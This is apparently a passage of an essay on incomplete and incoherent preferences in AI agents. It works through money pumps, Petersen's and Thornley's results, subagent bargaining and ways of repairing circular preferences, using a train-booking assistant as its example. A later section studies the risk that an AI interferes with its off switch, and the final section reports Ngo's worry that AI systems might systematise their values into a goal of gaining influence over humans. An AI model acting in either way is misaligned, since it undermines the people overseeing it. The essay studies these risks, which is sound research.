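The assistant can also ask why it cares about money. If every pound it saves goes towards something else its user wants, two £15 premiums cost as much as one £30 premium, and the £20 rule misrepresents what the user loses. But if the user's employer queries any premium above £20, the jump at £20 is real, and the rule may reflect something that matters. Or the assistant may find that it has no good way to compare the fast train with the slow one. It could then withdraw that comparison without replacing it, which would break the circle but leave its preferences incomplete.

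## Whether a reflecting agent needs complete preferences

If the assistant withdraws only its preference between the fast and slow trains, it still prefers the fast train to the middle one and the middle one to the slow one, so accepting transitivity would commit it to preferring fast to slow again. Suppose it reflects further and finds it has no settled rate for trading money against time. It is confident only that an hour is worth between £10 and £20, and it prefers one ticket to another only if that ticket is better at every rate in this range.

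The fast train costs £30 more than the slow one and saves two hours. If an hour is worth £10, the slow train is better by £10, and if an hour is worth £20, the fast train is better by £10, so the assistant has no preference between them. For the same reason, it has no preference between the middle train and either of the others. Any agent still working out what it wants is likely to have incomplete preferences like these.

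### Gaps and indifference

An agent that valued an hour at exactly £15 would also have no preference between the fast train at £70 and the slow one at £40, because it would be indifferent. If the fast fare fell by £1, that agent would prefer the fast train. The assistant would still have no preference, because the slow train would be better by £9 at the lowest rate and the fast train would be better by £11 at the highest. The fast fare would have to fall below £60 or rise above £80 before the assistant preferred either train. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that persists when one option improves slightly, and completeness forbids such gaps.

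Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), illustrates this test with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone torn between them might be just as torn if a dollar came with the egg. The test still works when an agent is forced to choose. If the assistant only sometimes takes the slow train over a fast ticket, whether the fast ticket is £70 or £69, but never pays £70 for a fast ticket when it could pay £69, its choices reveal a gap in its preferences.

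No utility function fits that pattern. The £69 fast ticket must have a higher utility than the £70 one. If having no preference means having equal utilities, the slow ticket must equal both, which is impossible. If the utilities differ, the function adds a preference that the assistant doesn't have. *Why Not Subagents?* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) argues that missing preferences cause trouble only in cases like this. When there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, a utility function can treat missing preferences as ties unless the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option, as with the two fast tickets and the slow one.

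A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, which a single utility function can't. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Robert Nau drops completeness from a standard list of axioms and shows that a set of expected utilities represents the preferences that remain. The assistant has one utility function for each hourly rate from £10 to £20, and it prefers one option to another when all of these functions rank the first higher.

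### A money pump for gaps

Suppose the assistant holds the fast ticket at £70. A dealer offers to exchange it for the slow ticket at £40, refunding the difference, and then to exchange the slow ticket for a fast one at £71. The assistant has no preference at either step, so it may accept both offers and end up paying £1 more for the same train. Accepting both is a dominated strategy, which means it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his defence of the axioms.

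Unlike the dealer who exploited the circular preferences, this one can't count on each offer being accepted. An assistant that tosses a coin whenever it has no preference will accept both offers only a quarter of the time. It can easily avoid the loss altogether by following a policy Thornley proposes, which is never to choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up a fast ticket at £70, the assistant would refuse one at £71 and keep the slow ticket.

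Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows in advance what offers it will get, and that it can work backwards from its last choice. He then proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference. Suppose the agent turns down X and goes on to a choice between Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. Taking Z then goes against the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But in that case, by transitivity, it also prefers X to Z. Both later options would be worse than X, so the agent would not have turned X down.

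Gustafsson could object that the policy, like resolute choice, is backward-looking. But a resolute agent with circular preferences has to refuse something it prefers at the last offer. The assistant has no preference between the slow ticket and the £71 fast one, so it loses nothing by its own standards if it decides between them by considering the £70 ticket it can no longer have.

An agent can also miss a gain. If the assistant kept whatever it held unless it preferred the offer, the dealer could never take its pound. But suppose accepting the slow ticket would have led to an offer of a fast one at £69. The assistant would refuse the slow ticket and keep its £70 one. To avoid this, it must also look ahead and not settle for anything worse than it could get later. Thornley later combined the two requirements in a rule he called Caprice. An agent following this rule rejects any sequence of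 trades if another available sequence is at least as good by each of the agent's utility functions and better by at least one.

### Whether there are coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" to argue that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Thornley defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. He finds that none of the results usually cited meets this definition.

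| Result | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | They state when a utility function represents an agent's preferences, and don't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | They constrain degrees of belief, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | It shows when degrees of belief behave like probabilities, and says nothing about preferences |
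| The complete class theorem | It does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences can resist those arguments too. The pump against the three-train circle still works, because the agent there has a preference between each pair of trains.

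A critic in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* said the title was like announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can satisfy a certain set of reasonable-looking conditions, and his result is still a theorem even if people reject those conditions. Thornley replied that he took his definition of a coherence theorem from earlier authors, and that his claim is true under that definition. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, tries to state the disputed claim precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general.

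The critic has a point about the word "coherence", since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does describe a kind of coherence. But no theorem in the table shows that gaps in a reflecting agent's preferences will leave it worse off, which is what the agent needs to know.

### Petersen's result

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends Thornley's defence to a much wider range of situations. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would permit it to. His agents' preferences need not be transitive, as long as no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons leads from an option back to itself with a strict preference along the way. An assistant that preferred fast to middle and middle to slow, but had no view on fast against slow, would meet this condition.

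Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans that specify what the agent will do in every situation it might reach. The agent discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, and then any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It may follow any remaining plan unless another of them was more choiceworthy at an earlier point. Under this rule, the assistant must refuse when the dealer offers the fast ticket for £71. Keeping the slow ticket has been acceptable from the start, but ending up with the £71 ticket was never acceptable, because the assistant could have kept the same seat for £70.

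Petersen proves that agents following this rule are invulnerable when they know what choices lie ahead. The result also holds when they are uncertain but can assign definite probabilities to events, as long as those probabilities don't depend on what they plan to do afterwards. Petersen doesn't need this condition if the agent works backwards from its last choices. He also assumes that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it carries one out.

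Stable preferences are a strong assumption for an agent that is still reflecting. Suppose the assistant swaps its £70 fast ticket for the slow one, thinks overnight, and concludes that an hour is worth at least £18. The two hours saved are now worth at least £36, so it prefers a fast ticket at £71 to the slow one at £40. If it buys the fast ticket, it will have lost £1 by trading. If it refuses, it acts against its new preference. Gaps in its preferences don't cause this problem, since an agent with complete preferences would also face it if they changed. But Petersen's theorem doesn't cover an agent that closes its gaps between trades.

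### Whether gaps disappear as choices accumulate

An agent that refuses anything worse than what it has turned down may gradually lose its freedom to choose. After turning down a fast ticket at £70 and a slow one at £40, the assistant must refuse to pay more for either. If it carries these refusals over from one journey to the next, they accumulate, and its behaviour may eventually resemble that of an agent with complete preferences. Thornley has accepted that this could happen after a wide enough range of choices, though perhaps only after a very long time. If the assistant regards a seat on Tuesday's train as a different option from a seat on Monday's, its refusals on Monday don't restrict its choices on Tuesday.

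Petersen calls this narrowing of the acceptable options "trammelling". He argues that it doesn't happen to an agent that knows what choices it might face, because each plan that was acceptable at the start remains acceptable until the agent picks one. He likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was arbitrary.

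Unexpected offers can cause trammelling. If the assistant gives up its £70 fast ticket and the dealer then unexpectedly offers one at £71, it has to keep the slow ticket, even though it has no preference between the two. Petersen proves a limit on trammelling when the options fall into separate classes and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes. The agent's choice between the best options of each class then stays arbitrary, however many choices it faces. But the assistant's options don't divide up like this. It can compare the £70 fast ticket with a £100 slow ticket, and the £100 slow ticket with a £40 slow one, but it can't compare the £70 fast ticket with the £40 slow one. The limit therefore doesn't apply to an agent whose preference gaps come from a vague exchange rate.

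In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Petersen had only moved the trammelling to the beginning, since the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replied that an agent offered the same options again might choose differently. Suppose the assistant can buy a fast ticket for £70, a fast ticket for £69 or a slow one for £40. It never picks the £70 ticket, and we could model it as indifferent between the other two. But if the slow fare then fell to £39, this model would predict that the assistant always takes the slow train, when it might still take the fast one for £69.

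As Wentworth says, a utility function fits what the agent does after picking a plan, but any record of choices fits some utility function. The one that fits this record would wrongly predict the assistant's next choice, so Petersen's agent is not a utility maximiser in the sense that helps with prediction.

### The argument for closing gaps

Wentworth once argued that a market of traders who each maximise a utility function can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, and that we can treat any such system as a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that the subagents would make deals with each other until the committee's preferences were complete. Wentworth and Lorell develop the idea with an example in which they share a pizza.

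| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The pair swap one pizza for another only if both men prefer the new one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the pair have preference gaps between anchovy and each of the other two.

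Suppose they will get either a mushroom or an anchovy pizza, with equal chances. If they get mushroom, someone will offer to swap it for anchovy, and if they get anchovy, someone will offer to swap it for pepperoni. With both vetoes, they keep what they get, so John's expected utility is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and David's is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If they agree beforehand to drop both vetoes, mushroom becomes anchovy and anchovy becomes pepperoni, so John's expected utility rises to (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and David's to (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. The chance of anchovy is still one half, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom as the other possible outcome.

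Neither man would drop his veto alone. If John alone dropped his, they would always end up with anchovy, and John's expected utility would fall to 1. If David alone dropped his, David's expected utility would fall to 1.5.

The deal doesn't always benefit both men. If the chance of mushroom is only 20%, dropping both vetoes raises John's expected utility from 1.2 to 2.6 but lowers David's from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. David agrees to drop his veto with a probability of 1/4, so that the chance of swapping anchovy for pepperoni, 0.8 × 1/4, equals the 0.2 chance of swapping mushroom for anchovy. Each man's expected utility then rises by 0.2.

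They generalise this to any option that has a gap with both members of a ranked pair. The agent randomly adopts new preferences, with probabilities chosen to keep that option as likely as before. This moves some probability from the worse member of the pair to the better one. Since an agent with such gaps can always improve its prospects by closing them, they conclude that only preferences with a utility function are stable. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch that still needs rigorous treatment. The utility function it produces only ranks a finite list of outcomes, so further argument is needed to show that the agent also satisfies the axioms for gambles.

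### Choosing a whole plan instead

Thornley replied that vetoing trades one at a time is only one way to choose with incomplete preferences. John and David could instead choose between four plans before they know which pizza is coming.

| Plan | Possible results | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Mushroom or anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy for mushroom | Anchovy either way | 1 | 3 |
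| Accept only pepperoni for anchovy | Mushroom or pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both offers | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |

Refusing both offers is worse for both men than accepting both. Under Caprice or Petersen's rule, they would reject the plan of refusing both, without either man changing his mind about any topping. So the loss that Wentworth and Lorell identify comes from judging trades separately, and an agent can avoid it without modifying itself.

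However, planning doesn't guarantee the same gain. None of the three remaining plans is better for both men than another. If they picked one arbitrarily, they might accept only the offer of anchovy for mushroom, which would leave John worse off than if they had refused both offers. To guarantee the gain in the original argument, they would need a further rule that no plan may leave either man worse off than refusing both offers. Accepting both is the only remaining plan that satisfies this rule.

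They would also have to stick to their plan. Suppose the mushroom pizza arrives and John wants to keep it. Keeping it is acceptable if they would have swapped an anchovy pizza for pepperoni, but not if they would have kept the anchovy too. Their decision therefore depends on what they would have done with a pizza they didn't get. As a pair they have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, so following the plan never goes against their joint preferences, although it can go against John's.

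Each of the remaining plans matches a complete ranking that the pair would have if they maximised a weighted average of their utilities, with weight w on John's and 1 − w on David's. If w is below 1/3, they rank anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom, so they accept only anchovy for mushroom. If w is between 1/3 and 2/3, they rank pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom, so they accept both offers. If w is above 2/3, they share John's ranking and accept only pepperoni for anchovy. Someone watching the pair carry out a plan could not tell whether they had planned or had adopted a ranking. But if they later had an anchovy pizza and were unexpectedly offered pepperoni, a pair that had completed its preferences with equal weights would accept, while a pair that had only made a plan would still have no preference.

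Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David look ahead when they make their deal but not when they trade. They call this "inconsistent myopia" and suggest that it could arise if a designer, evolution or a training process shaped the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead. Thornley accepts that a farsighted designer might want to complete such an agent's preferences, but he thinks the agent itself has no reason to, because it can plan if it can look ahead and will never notice the gain it missed if it can't.

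Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will get. Petersen's theorem covers that case, however many possible trades there are, if the agent can assign probabilities to them. But the number of plans grows quickly. Ten possible situations with a yes-or-no offer in each give 1,024 plans. A pair with a complete ranking can instead decide on each offer as it arrives, if no later trades depend on it. So an agent with little time to plan could reasonably complete its preferences, even though gaps in them need not lead it into dominated strategies.

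### Beliefs and bargaining

The deal also depends on how likely John and David think a mushroom pizza is. If both think the chance is m, dropping both vetoes changes John's expected utility by 2 − 3m and David's by 3m − 1, so both gain when m is between 1/3 and 2/3. But if John thinks the chance is 80% and David thinks it is 20%, each expects to lose 0.4. Randomising won't help, because each would agree only if the other were more than twice as likely to drop his veto. If their beliefs were swapped, each would expect to gain 1.4. Wentworth and Lorell mention different beliefs as a problem for their argument, and suggest that bets or insurance might solve it.

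Even when a deal would benefit both sides, negotiating it could use up more than the 0.5 that each man gains in the original case. People may also hide how much they want something. A theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that when a buyer and a seller each have private information about what a good is worth to them, no voluntary arrangement without outside money can guarantee every worthwhile trade. An agent also gains nothing by filling a gap in its preferences if the offers never come.

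These obstacles are more serious for markets and committees than for a single agent, which normally has one set of beliefs and no one to bargain with. But a single agent may also have no one inside it who loses out. The assistant's lowest and highest hourly rates correspond to John and David in the mathematics, but they are not parties who can refuse a trade. In the discussion of his post, Petersen distinguished an agent with incomplete preferences from a group that merely behaves like one. Wentworth expected a single agent to commit in advance to whatever its subagents would agree on, but said he had never worked through the mathematics.

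Another of Wentworth and Lorell's caveats brings their view closer to Thornley's. A pizza topping can be valuable because of what it can be traded for. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, the pair should want mushroom now, but want it less as the time for trading runs out. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that their subagents may need to commit to policies instead of fixed preferences. Committing to a policy is much the same as choosing a plan in advance, which an agent can do without completing its preferences.

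### Reasons to keep gaps or close them

This dispute is of interest partly because Thornley has proposed building gaps into AI systems on purpose. An AI with a gap between earlier and later shutdown would have no reason to spend resources on pressing its off switch or protecting it. But an agent with gaps can still have a reason to swap between options when the swap leads to something it prefers. If the assistant knows that giving up its £70 fast ticket for the slow one will lead to an offer of a fast ticket at £69, it will make the first swap, although it has no preference between those two tickets. A commenter on Petersen's post worried that an AI would likewise interfere with its off switch if it expected to gain from doing so. Petersen agreed that his rule isn't enough to prevent this, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions.

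Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safe AI has to handle incomplete preferences, but they mean people's preferences, not the AI's own. In their model, a robot learns what a person wants from the person's choices. Developers commonly train language models on human judgments about which of two answers is better, without letting the judges say that they can't compare them. A judge who has to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and so look irrational to the robot. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot will always defer to a fully rational person, but that with a less rational one it must also represent its own uncertainty about what the person wants. They therefore drop the assumption that human preferences are complete.

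The paper handles shutdown differently, by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task. This violates the continuity axiom, because no amount of success at another task can make up for disobeying the instruction. The paper therefore supports building AI systems that recognise gaps in human preferences, but it gives no reason to expect gaps in a system's own preferences to last.

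An agent might also want to close its gaps because it dislikes having them. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* models such agents, including some that find a whole set of options less attractive if it contains even one incomparable pair. The train assistant could close its gaps for this reason without meeting a dealer.

Planning ahead removes one reason for an agent to close gaps in its preferences, but doesn't give it a reason to keep them. An agent usually has reason to protect its existing preferences, since it expects to satisfy them less well if they change. But if the assistant started always choosing the £70 fast ticket over the £40 slow one, it wouldn't be choosing anything it now considers worse. It could settle on any hourly rate between £10 and £20 without going against its present preferences, and those preferences don't determine which rate it should choose. Thornley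 has called this lack of a reason to keep the gaps a serious limitation of his proposal.

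## Choosing among ways to make preferences coherent

An agent can decide to become coherent without knowing which coherent preferences to adopt. The train assistant could settle on any of several rankings, but it would choose among them using the same preferences that are in conflict. It faces this choice only if it is able to change its preferences.

### When reform happens and what it costs

AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence. The loss it can realistically expect must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of that loss must motivate it to become coherent, rather than conclude that losing money is fine because each trade was good. It must also be able to change its own preferences.

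An assistant may even fail to detect that its preferences are circular. It can look for circles among a hundred trains by comparing all 4,950 pairs. But a standard sorting program compares fewer than 600 of them and infers the rest, so an assistant that relies on one will produce a ranking without checking any pairs that contradict it.

For people, the expected loss from incoherence may be small. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for studies of money pumps and related bets. None of the 107 articles they found showed a real person being repeatedly exploited through circular choices. They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Suppose someone chooses lottery A over lottery B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A dealer can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, which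 leaves her $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles on reversals, only four tested whether they cost people anything.

In those four experiments, people mostly learned to protect themselves. In one, the reversal rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of losing money to such trades. In another, reversals disappeared in all but 2 of 54 participants after three rounds. In a third, the trades cut the average cost of a reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals rarer.

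The literature search mainly shows that few researchers have looked for losses. The experiments better support leaving incoherent preferences alone, because an agent that notices a loss quickly can wait for one and then correct the comparison that caused it. This policy is riskier for an AI system that acts on a large scale. If the train assistant made its 3p round trip once for each of a million users, it would lose £30,000, and no single user would have much reason to complain. An agent can also lose money without meeting a dealer, as Grace's Assistant-Bot did when it wasted a dollar a week on an ordinary gym membership.

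Arkes and colleagues also point out that coherence can take more computation than an agent has, and that it does not guarantee good judgment. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, has coherent beliefs that could kill people. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that it does and a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent but far better informed. An agent with an hour to improve itself might do better to check its facts than to make its beliefs more coherent.

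The AI could also make its preferences coherent temporarily. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of possible jobs, such as a short commute or a private office, and then to choose between two job offers. By the time they chose, the students rated the features of their preferred job more favourably than before, and those of the other job less favourably. A week later, these ratings had returned close to their original levels. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes. In the first experiment, however, students had also given less importance to their preferred job's weak points while choosing, and this change had not clearly reversed a week later.

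The train assistant could likewise resolve its circular preferences for a single booking and then forget how it did so. This takes little effort, but if it resolved them differently each time, a dealer who traded with it repeatedly could still profit from it.

### Different repairs of one circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B with strength 3, B to C with strength 2, and C to A with strength 1. The strength might be how much the agent would pay to get the option it prefers. These preferences are incoherent because they form a cycle, and there are at least three ways to repair them, meaning to change them so that they are coherent.

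The agent could drop its weakest comparison, C over A. The remaining comparisons, A over B and B over C, then imply A over C by transitivity. Utilities of 5 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C preserve the strengths of both remaining comparisons exactly.

Or it could adjust all three comparisons. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method for ranking things such as films from large numbers of incomplete and conflicting ratings. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) calls it HodgeRank. It looks for the utilities whose differences come as close as possible to the strengths of the comparisons, using squared errors to measure closeness. For this agent, the calculation goes as follows:

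1. Treat each strength as a difference in utility. The agent would need u(A) − u(B) = 3, u(B) − u(C) = 2 and u(C) − u(A) = 1.
2. Add the three equations. The left sides cancel to 0 but the right sides add up to 6, so no utilities satisfy all three. Jiang and colleagues call this sum around a triangle its curl. It is zero exactly when the three comparisons fit together.
3. Write down the total squared error: E = (u(A) − u(B) − 3)² + (u(B) − u(C) − 2)² + (u(C) − u(A) − 1)².
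4. Set u(C) = 0, since only differences matter. E is smallest where its derivatives with respect to u(A) and u(B) are both zero, which gives 2u(A) − u(B) = 2 and 2u(B) − u(A) = −1.
5. Solve these two equations to get u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0.

The method spreads the surplus of 6 evenly by subtracting 2 from each comparison. A over B falls from 3 to 1, B over C from 2 to 0, and C over A from 1 to −1, so the agent now prefers A to C. A ends up one unit above B and C, which are tied.

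The agent could also redescribe its options, as Broome's traveller did, and keep every choice it makes between pairs.

| Repair | A or B | B or C | C or A | All three on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the weakest comparison | A | B | A | A |
| Least squares | A | Either | A | A |
| Redescribe the options | A | B | C | Still undecided |

All of these repairs start from the same preferences, so those preferences do not determine the result.

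Jiang and colleagues also give a test of how far to trust a least-squares ranking, and this ranking does badly on it. The squared strengths of the original preferences add up to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the remaining squared errors add up to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so the ranking accounts for only a seventh of the total squared strength. When the remainder is this large, they say, the data may have no reasonable overall ranking. They also don't assume that a circle is a mistake, since even a single person who judges by several criteria can have circular preferences.

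The problem is worse for the original train assistant, because its £20 rule determines which train it chooses but not how strongly it prefers that train. If we give all three comparisons a strength of 1, least squares subtracts 1 from each and leaves the assistant indifferent between the fast, middle and slow trains.

### Changing as little as possible

A natural standard is to make preferences coherent while changing them as little as possible. AI Impacts expects reformed agents to have preferences close to their original ones, but with less conflict among them. If an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue balls than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin.

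That seems right for the dolphin, but it doesn't choose between A, B and C until the agent decides how to measure change.

| What the agent minimises | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of comparisons reversed | Three rankings tie: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B |
| Total strength of the comparisons reversed | A, then B, then C |
| Sum of squared errors | A, then B and C tied |
| Sum of absolute errors | Every ranking ties, and so does complete indifference |

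The last row follows from the surplus of 6, because the errors must add up to at least 6 whatever utilities the agent adopts. The agent can reach that minimum by putting the whole error on one comparison or dividing it among the comparisons in countless ways. Utilities of 5, 2 and 0 miss one comparison by 6, while complete indifference misses the three comparisons by 3, 2 and 1. Jiang and colleagues consider this measure because a few extreme ratings distort it less.

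In *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences*, Stuart Armstrong proposes another measure. He multiplies each squared error by the strength of the comparison, so that strong preferences move less than weak ones. In our example, his formula puts A above B by 21/11, or about 1.9, and B above C by 4/11, or about 0.4. Dropping the weakest comparison gives the same order, but the two repairs lead to different choices between gambles. An agent that dropped its weakest comparison would be indifferent between B for certain and a 40% chance of A with C otherwise, while an agent that used Armstrong's formula would be indifferent when the chance of A was 16%.

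The ranking also depends on how the agent measures strength. If it squares its strengths, so that they become 9, 4 and 1, least squares ranks C above B. If it takes their logarithms instead, least squares ranks B above C. An agent that knows only which of its preferences are stronger has no reason to favour either scale.

Listing the same option more than once can even change which option ranks first. Suppose the agent lists three identical copies of C. Least squares then counts both B's advantage over C and C's advantage over A three times. B now ranks first, 0.6 above A, and the copies of C are 0.2 below A. A comment under *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited* describes a similar problem in an earlier version of Armstrong's method, where adding trivial copies reversed the order of two options. An agent would therefore have to decide what counts as one option before using such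 a method.

Practical limits might decide which method an agent uses. With many options, finding the ranking that reverses the fewest comparisons becomes computationally intractable, while least squares remains easy to compute. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* describes how researchers used a variant of least squares to rank 17,770 films from more than 100 million ratings. Ease of calculation is a reason to use a method, but it gives the agent no evidence that the result is what it wants.

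Redescribing the options doesn't reverse any choice, so it ranks best under any standard that counts only changed choices. AI Impacts does not expect agents to make their preferences coherent this way. It thinks an agent is unlikely to end up "very much wanting" one particular sequence of red and blue balls. So when it predicts that agents will stay close to their original preferences, it also assumes that they will keep caring about fairly simple and familiar things.

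### Asking the agent which repair it prefers

The agent could compare repairs by what each would lead it to choose. Three repairs each reverse only one of its comparisons, and when A, B and C are all available, these repairs lead it to choose A, B and C respectively. The agent prefers A to B, so it prefers the repair that leads to A over the one that leads to B. By the same reasoning, it prefers the repair that leads to B over the one that leads to C, and the one that leads to C over the one that leads to A. Its preferences among these repairs are therefore circular, like its original preferences.

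The AI can't choose among repairs by trying one and seeing whether it approves of the result, because each repaired version would approve of itself. A version that ranks A first would think it a mistake to have become one that ranks B first, and vice versa.

Higher-order preferences, which are preferences about preferences, might break the circle. Armstrong has proposed a way to build a utility function from a person's conflicting preferences, so that an AI system could act on it. He starts from what he calls partial preferences, which compare a few situations in one respect and hold everything else fixed, such as wishing to be rich instead of poor. Each has a weight, and his formula combines them. Higher-order preferences then raise or lower the weights, and further preferences can change the method of combination. Armstrong says that the procedure constructs a utility function rather than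 discovering one.

*Full toy model for preference learning* describes an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. Sloppy training has left it with jumbled preferences about bins, floor tiles and the belt, and it cares more about the cubes than the eggs. It also has higher-order preferences that only the bins should matter and that it should treat cubes and eggs alike. The first outweighs the robot's preferences about the belt and eliminates them. The second brings its preferences about cubes and eggs closer together, but isn't strong enough to make them equal.

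The example also shows how the procedure fills gaps in the robot's preferences. The robot has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else, so the formula gives the two groups the same average value. Some places on the belt therefore get positive scores, although the robot thinks each step along the belt makes things worse. Armstrong calls these values odd, and the robot avoids them only because a higher-order preference removes them.

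In our three-option example, suppose the agent wishes its preference for A over B were weaker, and this wish reduces the strength of that preference from 3 to 1. The strengths are now 1, 2 and 1, and Armstrong's formula ranks B first, A second and C third, with a difference of 0.6 at each step. A modest higher-order preference has therefore changed the winner. This helps if the agent endorses the wish on reflection, but the wish could also be an old habit it has never examined.

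Armstrong limits the regress of higher-order preferences by requiring each one to refer only to preferences below it. He treats preferences that refer to themselves, or to one another in a loop, as an unsolved problem. He combines the preferences at the top using his standard formula, so the procedure rests on a rule that the agent did not choose. He hopes that the many possible versions of the procedure would all avoid disastrous results, which is a much weaker requirement than agreement.

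### Bargaining between concerns

The agent could instead treat its conflicting concerns as if they belonged to different people and look for a deal between them. The previous section used this idea to fill gaps. The agent can also use it to choose a repair without first deciding which concern should take priority.

Suppose the assistant divides its £20 rule into a concern for speed and a concern for savings.

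| Outcome | Speed | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Fast train | 10 | 0 |
| Middle train | 6 | 5 |
| Slow train | 0 | 10 |
| No trip | 0 | 0 |

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what they would get if they failed to agree. If failure means no trip, the products are 10 × 0 = 0 for the fast train, 6 × 5 = 30 for the middle train and 0 × 10 = 0 for the slow train. The middle train has the largest product, and no lottery between trains gives a larger one. Doubling all the savings scores would double every product and leave the choice unchanged. Nash's method therefore avoids the need for a common unit, which made it hard for the assistant to average two hypotheses about its own values.

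But the result depends heavily on what happens if there is no deal. If the assistant holds a fast ticket that it keeps by default, any other train would be worse for speed, so the bargain leaves it with the fast train. If it holds a slow ticket instead, any other train would be worse for savings, so it keeps the slow train. The same two concerns could therefore lead to any of the three trains.

The number of bargainers also affects the best deal. If the assistant splits its concern for savings into two, one for the user's budget and one for the employer's, with identical scores, then savings enters the product twice. The best deal becomes a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the middle train and a one-third chance of the slow one, even though only the way the assistant counts its concerns has changed.

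Bargaining also requires each concern to be coherent. Speed and savings are, but the assistant had to assume that they were the reasons behind a rule that mentions only a £20 threshold. An agent whose concerns were circular would have to repair them before it could use bargaining.

### Finding a simpler principle

All the methods so far treat the agent's comparisons as data to fit. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a more ambitious reform, in which an agent comes to see its values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader values. Ngo compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare.

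He thinks this process balances simplicity against what he calls conservatism, which means keeping existing values and goals. Utilitarians give simplicity unusually large weight and accept conclusions that other people reject. Most people systematise less, and only in some areas. They may extend their concern for friends and family to strangers, but they seldom try to derive their food preferences from a principle.

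The obvious way to simplify the train assistant's preferences is to value each hour saved at a constant rate. A rate above £15 is the more conservative choice, because it fits more of the assistant's three comparisons than a lower rate does. But on other routes, no constant rate fits the £20 rule well. Under that rule, the assistant pays £20 to save ten minutes, which implies at least £120 an hour, and refuses to pay £21 to save five hours, which implies no more than £4.20 an hour, so any single rate would reverse many of its bookings.

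A broader principle might be to serve the user's interests and value speed and savings only as means to that end. This explains why the assistant cared about either of them, and it applies to questions that the £20 rule can't answer, such as whether to suggest a video call instead. Because it applies so broadly, it could also lead the assistant to do things that have little to do with booking trains.

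Ngo's main worry is that AI systems could systematise their values in harmful ways. A system that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might systematise these into the goal of gaining influence over humans. One that values obedience and human morality might arrive at the goal of doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. A system that began with all four values could find either goal simpler than the original set. Simplicity can also favour narrower values. For example, a system that values acquiring resources might come to value only money if it never encounters any other resource, which Ngo calls value concretization. And if one principle covers all but one of an agent's values, the agent may discard the remaining value as a needless complication.

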